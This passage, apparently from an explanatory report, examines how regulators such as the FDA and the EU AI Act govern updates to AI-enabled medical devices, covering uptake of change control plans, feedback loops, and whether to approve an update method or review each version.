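Local versions are hard to test because each hospital has few cases. A hospital with 200 unstable episodes, for example, would need to measure a sensitivity of about 92% to show that its version of the monitor has a sensitivity above 88%, so a version exactly as good as the original would usually fail. The manufacturer could combine results from many hospitals, but this would test the updating method and not any one hospital's version.

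### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*. Of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

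The researchers also checked what the 43 plans reported:

| Part of the plan | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How users will be notified | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

More than a quarter of the plans lacked at least one part that the FDA recommends. These figures come from public FDA databases, so the plans that the FDA reviewed may include some of the missing parts. Even so, a hospital can't always find out how its device may change. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% announced updates through labelling or instructions for use, and only 33% through the device's own interface, where a doctor would be more likely to see them.

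Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers haven't yet been identified. One is probably the work involved, since lawyers quoted in Eglovitch's *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (2025) warned companies not to underestimate the time a plan takes. Plans are also optional, as FDA officials stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). If the FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on a plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Manufacturers that don't intend to retrain their devices have no use for a plan.

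Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was updated this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set. The subgroup check is stricter than the overall targets, but it still doesn't count individual flips.

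### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. High-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, must pass a conformity assessment before sale. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are exempt if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

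*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two uncertainties. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be, whereas the FDA gives several pages of questions to answer. The EU's separate medical device rules also have no direct equivalent of a "substantial modification". A manufacturer could therefore avoid a new assessment under the AI Act but still have to discuss the update with the body that certifies the device.

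Article 15 addresses the feedback loops that affect hospital risk models. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. The FDA has no separate rule on this, but it asks whether label errors could be correlated with the device's own errors, as happens when a false alarm seems to come true.

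Article 15 may leave gaps, depending on how regulators read it. A correct prediction may not count as a biased output, even when the treatment it prompts lowers the recorded risk. A locked model that its manufacturer retrains twice a year may not count as one that "continues to learn" after sale, although retraining it can create the same feedback loop.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. Under the Act as adopted, they will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028.

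The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for change plans in 2023. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since finalised a document on how regulators may adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Approving a method or approving each version

When the FDA authorises a plan, it approves a method of updating the device and doesn't see the results before release. Whether this protects patients as well as reviewing each version depends on what those reviews would add.

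The main argument for approving the method is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, improvements could reach patients later because of regulatory bottlenecks. If every update needs a new submission, a manufacturer may decide that a modest improvement isn't worth submitting, and hospitals will keep using a model that is getting worse.

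Approving the method in a plan also fixes the pass marks before anyone knows the results. A manufacturer that submits a finished update without a plan could choose the measure on which the update looks best.

The main counterargument is that the manufacturer judges its own work. Suppose an update falls just short of the required standard and has a 2.5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the manufacturer tries 20 such updates, each on fresh test cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing test cases causes a further problem, because developers gradually learn what works on them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this, but relies on them to do what they say. It also allows a second test if the manufacturer finds that the cause of a failure was unrelated to the plan. An outside reviewer would be more likely to question that finding.

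A plan can also cover only the problems foreseen when it was written. If treatment prompted by the device has distorted the new labels, the training and test data may be wrong in the same way, and the update will pass its tests. A reviewer who saw only the test results for that version would probably approve it too. Reviewing each version guards better against careless or selective testing than against bad labels.

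Monitoring after release matters under either system because it is the only check that uses cases from after the update. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make changes under a plan. Labels that arrive late and feedback loops limit what manufacturers can learn from this monitoring.

The same disagreement has reappeared over generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from fixed classes. In August, the FDA (2026) asked how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), argued that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber supported judging risk by how independently a device acts and how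 serious a wrong output would be.

The same two questions could help decide which updates need individual review. A plan seems sufficient for retraining a tool that only reorders a radiologist's queue, because the radiologist still reads every image. For an intensive care alarm, where a missed episode can be fatal, the FDA could require the manufacturer to submit the test results, including negative flips, a few weeks before release. This would be quicker than a full review and let someone outside the company see the results before patients depend on the update.
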